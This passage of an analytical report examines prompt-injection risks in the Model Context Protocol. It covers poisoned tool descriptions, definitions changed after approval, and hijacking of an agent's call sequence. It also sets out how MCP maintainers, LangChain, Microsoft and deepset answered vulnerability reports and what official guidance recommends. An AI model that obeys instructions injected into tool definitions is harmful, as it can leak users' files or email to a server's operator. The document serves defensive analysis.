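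The host has much less protection. No defence covers more than 38 percent of the attacks in that layer, and none covers control-flow hijacking, in which malicious text redirects the agent's sequence of calls. Yet the host is the last place where ordinary software can stop a harmful call before it reaches a server. Most of the limits described above, including separate sessions and data-flow rules, would have to operate there.

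The network layer has the fewest defences. Between one and three of the 13 defences cover any attacks on it, depending on which part of the paper one counts from. In one such attack, someone intercepts and changes the messages between a client and a server, so a harmless definition from an honest server could be poisoned by the time it reaches the host.

The comparison understates the work on limits, since its 13 defences don't include CaMeL or ACE.

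## Who is responsible for checking tool definitions

Several parties could check a tool definition before the model acts on it: the maintainers of MCP, the developers of the library that handles the connection, the host's developer, and the person or organization that adds the server. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that inspected descriptions. They reported their findings to four organizations before publishing, and all four declined to treat them as vulnerabilities.

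### Five reports, five rejections

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of MCP's software development kit (SDK) | Tools that change after approval | The protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". |
| LangChain, first report | Whether data from servers is authentic | The library should pass on what it receives and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". |
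| LangChain, second report | A function that skips checking inputs to MCP tools against their schemas | It is "functioning as intended". |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Changes to a tool's schema | An attacker would already have to control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | This is "trusted configuration behavior", and users should vet a server as they would any outside service. |

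Only deepset promised to change anything. It agreed to make the consequences of trusting a server clearer in its documentation.

LangChain's second rejection matters least for tool poisoning, because the server's author writes the schema. Checking inputs against it would catch some of the model's mistakes but wouldn't stop a malicious author.

### How strong are the reasons?

MCP's maintainers can argue that a protocol cannot filter tool descriptions by their meaning. A specification sets the format of messages, and no format rule can separate "look up the customer number first" from "open the key file first". Shaikh and Montaruli propose a field that marks text as either prose or an instruction, but the server's author would fill it in, so it would be no more reliable than an annotation.

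A protocol can still impose rules that don't depend on what a tool definition means. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a login token meant for another service and forwards it unchanged. MCP could also require clients to compare each definition with the one the user approved, and to ask for approval again if it has changed. The maintainers couldn't force anyone to obey, but a client that skipped the comparison would no longer conform to the standard. So the objection to the maintainers' position holds for definitions that change after approval, but not for those that were malicious from the start.

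The maintainers are also right not to rely on a notice from the attacker's own server. But they suggest reviewing tool calls instead, which happens after the model has read the new definition. Reviewing the definition itself would address the reported problem more directly.

A good practical argument supports LangChain's position. A library that deleted suspicious sentences would break some legitimate tools, and the application's developer might struggle to find out why. But a library can check a description without editing it. It could warn the developer, store a hash, or let the developer plug in a scanner. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, this would add very little delay, because all the frameworks they tested request a server's tool list at most once per session.

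A separate program can also check tool definitions. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes how the company's pinning wrapper can also have a language model scan tool descriptions and server instructions for injected commands. LangChain therefore has a good reason not to rewrite descriptions, but not to rule out all validation. Blocking tools by default would be harder to justify, because a simple scanner flags many legitimate descriptions.

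Microsoft and deepset can argue that anyone who installs software has chosen to trust its author. This is most convincing for a local server without a sandbox, which can read the user's files whether or not its tool description is poisoned. It is much less convincing for a remote server, whose operator can reach those files only through the model. A user who connects a weather service to get forecasts has not agreed to share their email with it.

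The comparison with other outside services has a similar weakness, because an ordinary program treats a weather service's reply as data, whereas a tool definition also guides what the model does next. The user may also have vetted an earlier version of the definition. The objection holds for remote and sandboxed servers, and for any definition that has changed since the user reviewed it.

Microsoft gives its cloud customers stricter advice. In *MCP03*, it explains that tool descriptions "act as instructions" and recommends having a model inspect them before approval, keeping an internal list of approved tools, and reviewing every change. This advice is consistent with Microsoft's reply about AutoGen if "trusted" means that somebody has already done the review. But a developer who reads only that MCP servers are trusted might not realize that they need to do the review themselves.

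The case for making the host responsible is that only the host sees the whole session, so only it can notice shadowing. The host can also withhold a tool or refuse a call.

Hosts have limits too. A host can't see a remote server's code, and a small team building a host may know little about security. These limits are good reasons to give host developers better libraries and safer defaults rather than leave all the work to them, but they don't show that anyone else could make the final decision.

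### What MCP counts as a vulnerability

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers flaws in the specification and the official SDKs. Its examples include ways around login checks, leaked tokens, sandbox escapes, access to another customer's data, and programming errors such as injection or unsafe use of memory. The policy page doesn't mention tool descriptions. An SDK that delivers a poisoned description unchanged is working as designed, so this case would not fit easily among the examples. Prompt injection can succeed without the kind of coding bug that the policy calls injection.

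The policy also describes behaviour that the maintainers consider intentional. The main example is that the SDK doesn't protect a host and a local server from each other. The two usually communicate over `stdio`, the standard channels through which programs on one computer exchange text. According to Model Context Protocol, a malicious server can already run any code, and a malicious client fully controls the server it started.

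If a client or its local server can only crash or overload the other, the SDK's maintainers want an ordinary bug report. They treat it as a possible vulnerability if the same code is reachable over a remote connection or if it allows an escape from a sandbox. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced access has to enforce that restriction themselves, because the SDK's local connection "is not a sandbox".

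This reasoning is sound for local servers, and it resembles Microsoft's reply about AutoGen. It doesn't apply to a remote server's tool descriptions, because the remote operator doesn't already control the user's computer.

### The dispute over starting local servers

A related disagreement became public in April 2026. To start a local server, a host runs a command from its configuration. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, describes applications that let outsiders influence this command, so an attacker could run programs of their choice. The command ran even if no MCP server started. OX reported the problem to more than 30 projects and asked Anthropic to fix it in the official SDKs.

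Anthropic declined, writing in a statement quoted by ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to urge caution with such connections and emphasize that developers were responsible for securing their code. OX replied that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not be expected to find and fix the problem on their own.

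Other companies mostly agreed with Anthropic's view of the design. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes the replies OX received. LangChain assigned responsibility to "the application author", and Cursor pointed out that the user must accept a change to the configuration.

Anthropic's reason works for a code editor that asks before using a new command, but it works poorly for Agent Zero, where OX found that someone without a login could supply the command, and for Windsurf, where the attack needed no action by the user. Still, this part of the SDK is meant to start programs, and those applications let outsiders control a setting they should not have been able to change.

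OX proposed adding a list of permitted commands to the SDKs. According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, it also proposed sandboxing and making developers opt in to a "dangerous mode". A safer default would probably have prevented some of the attacks. But OX itself found a product whose command list an attacker could bypass by changing the arguments of a permitted command, so a list alone would not have given the instant protection OX described.

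Poisoned tool descriptions raise a different problem from local commands. A command runs as ordinary code without involving a model, and software can compare it exactly with a list of approved commands and arguments. A description causes harm only if a model follows it, and nobody can list every acceptable sentence. Users also have a chance to read a command before accepting it, but they may never see the server's tool descriptions. So even if Anthropic is right about local commands, that doesn't settle who should check descriptions.

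### What official and industry guidance recommends

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) gives most of the work to organizations that adopt MCP and developers who implement it. The agency advises organizations to audit server code as strictly as they can, run servers locally when they process private data, and filter outgoing connections. It warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities without anyone approving the change.

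The NSA's advice is less specific about tool definitions. It recommends caution with tool discovery unless the organization can verify where the tools come from or check their authorization. Neither check would expose an instruction hidden by a known author. The agency also wants clearer specifications from the protocol's maintainers, and it concludes that MCP's security currently depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

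Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) deals with definitions directly. The coalition is an industry group, and the paper's editors work for NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google. They recommend treating all data from MCP servers as untrusted, including tool definitions, which is stricter than the replies from Microsoft and deepset. The duties are spread across several parties:

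- **Server developers** should sign their code and list the components it contains.
- **Organizations that deploy servers** should verify the signatures, review each server's security and allow only approved ones.
- **Tool developers** should not rely on the model to enforce security rules.
- **Designers of hosts and tools** should not rely solely on users, who may get tired of security prompts.

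The coalition lists overreliance on the model as a threat specific to MCP. Today's frameworks are exposed to this threat because they rely on the model for nearly all their resistance to poisoned descriptions.

OWASP's *MCP Top 10* includes tool poisoning but doesn't make any single party responsible for preventing it. The list is for AI developers, machine learning engineers and security practitioners. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) is for organizations that use other people's servers. Its recommendations include sandboxing clients, controlling how servers are discovered, and setting up a process for approving servers.

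None of this guidance is binding on developers in general, but it fairly consistently recommends that whoever deploys a server vet it and that other parties make vetting easier.

### Does a refusal show that nobody is responsible?

Shaikh and Montaruli describe the five rejections as a "structural accountability vacuum" in which responsibility is passed from each layer to the next, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

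MCP's maintainers place responsibility on the host, deepset places it on the users who configure servers, and LangChain placed it on the application's author in the OX dispute. The same developer or organization often fills all three roles. Shaikh and Montaruli interpret LangChain's replies to their reports as leaving the duty to model providers, but the replies they quote don't mention model providers.

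The five reports concerned an SDK and three frameworks, not a finished host application or a model, so the rejections don't show that host developers or model providers refuse responsibility. Model providers already supply some protection, since training is the most likely reason that the newest Claude models resisted almost all the attacks in the study. But as Shaikh and Montaruli point out, no provider guarantees this resistance by contract, and an update could weaken it.

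A team can reject a vulnerability report because it finds no defect in its own software, and still think the problem needs work. The Model Context Protocol project gave its Security Interest Group the task of examining server identity and changes made after approval, which suggests that some people at the protocol level accept some responsibility. The group's charter leaves instructions for securing particular host applications to the makers of those products. It also lists as an open question, with no assigned lead, whether the protocol, the registry or a separate standard should protect the supply of server software.

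Even if every party had refused, one of them could still be responsible. If a landlord and a tenant both refuse to fix a broken lock, the lease may still require one of them to do it. Establishing what someone is obliged to do requires a further principle, because a refusal is only evidence of what they accept.

Responsibility could plausibly belong to whoever can prevent the harm with the least effort or to whoever chose to take the risk. Under the first principle, library developers should detect changed definitions, because they could write the check once for thousands of applications. OX made a similar argument about the SDKs. Under the second principle, the organization that connected the server is responsible. Much of the dispute comes from people applying one principle or the other without stating it.

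"Vacuum" is a fair description of current practice in frameworks. A developer who assumes the library checks tool descriptions usually ends up with no check at all.

### How browsers and app stores divide the work

Browsers and app stores also deal with software from strangers, and neither makes one party do everything.

Web standards require browsers to normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's data. Browsers enforce this rule without judging what either site's text means. Browser makers also warn users about known dangerous sites. Site owners can add a Content Security Policy to limit where the browser may load a page's scripts from.

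Scanning tool descriptions only slightly resembles enforcing a Content Security Policy, although Shaikh and Montaruli compare the two. A browser enforces an exact list written by the site's owner, who wants to keep attackers out. A description scanner has to guess at the meaning of text that an attacker may have written.

App stores are a closer comparison. The store reviews an app and can remove it later, the operating system limits what the app can access, and the user grants permissions such as access to contacts. Reviewers miss some malicious apps, but those apps still need the user's permission to read contacts.

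MCP registries, the equivalent of app stores, review submissions unevenly. OX Security placed a test package in 9 of the 11 it tried. SecurityWeek cites GitHub as an exception and as proof that checks at installation are possible. Even a thorough review would not prevent a rug pull, in which a server changes its tool definitions after approval, and a shared session doesn't separate servers the way an operating system separates apps.

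MCP could still divide the work in a similar way. To guard against a rug pull, for example, the duties could fall to these parties:

1. The protocol would require clients to detect changes to approved definitions.
2. The library would make the comparison and report any difference.
3. The host would withhold a changed tool and ask for a review.
4. In a company, a trained reviewer would decide whether to accept the change. At home, the user would have to decide.
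5. If the reviewer or user wrongly accepted it, the host's limits on data and the model's training could still prevent harm.

The first three steps don't require judging what a definition means, so the developers have little excuse for leaving them to someone else. If a definition was malicious from the start, someone has to notice when approving the server, and the organization that chose to connect the server is usually best placed to arrange that review.
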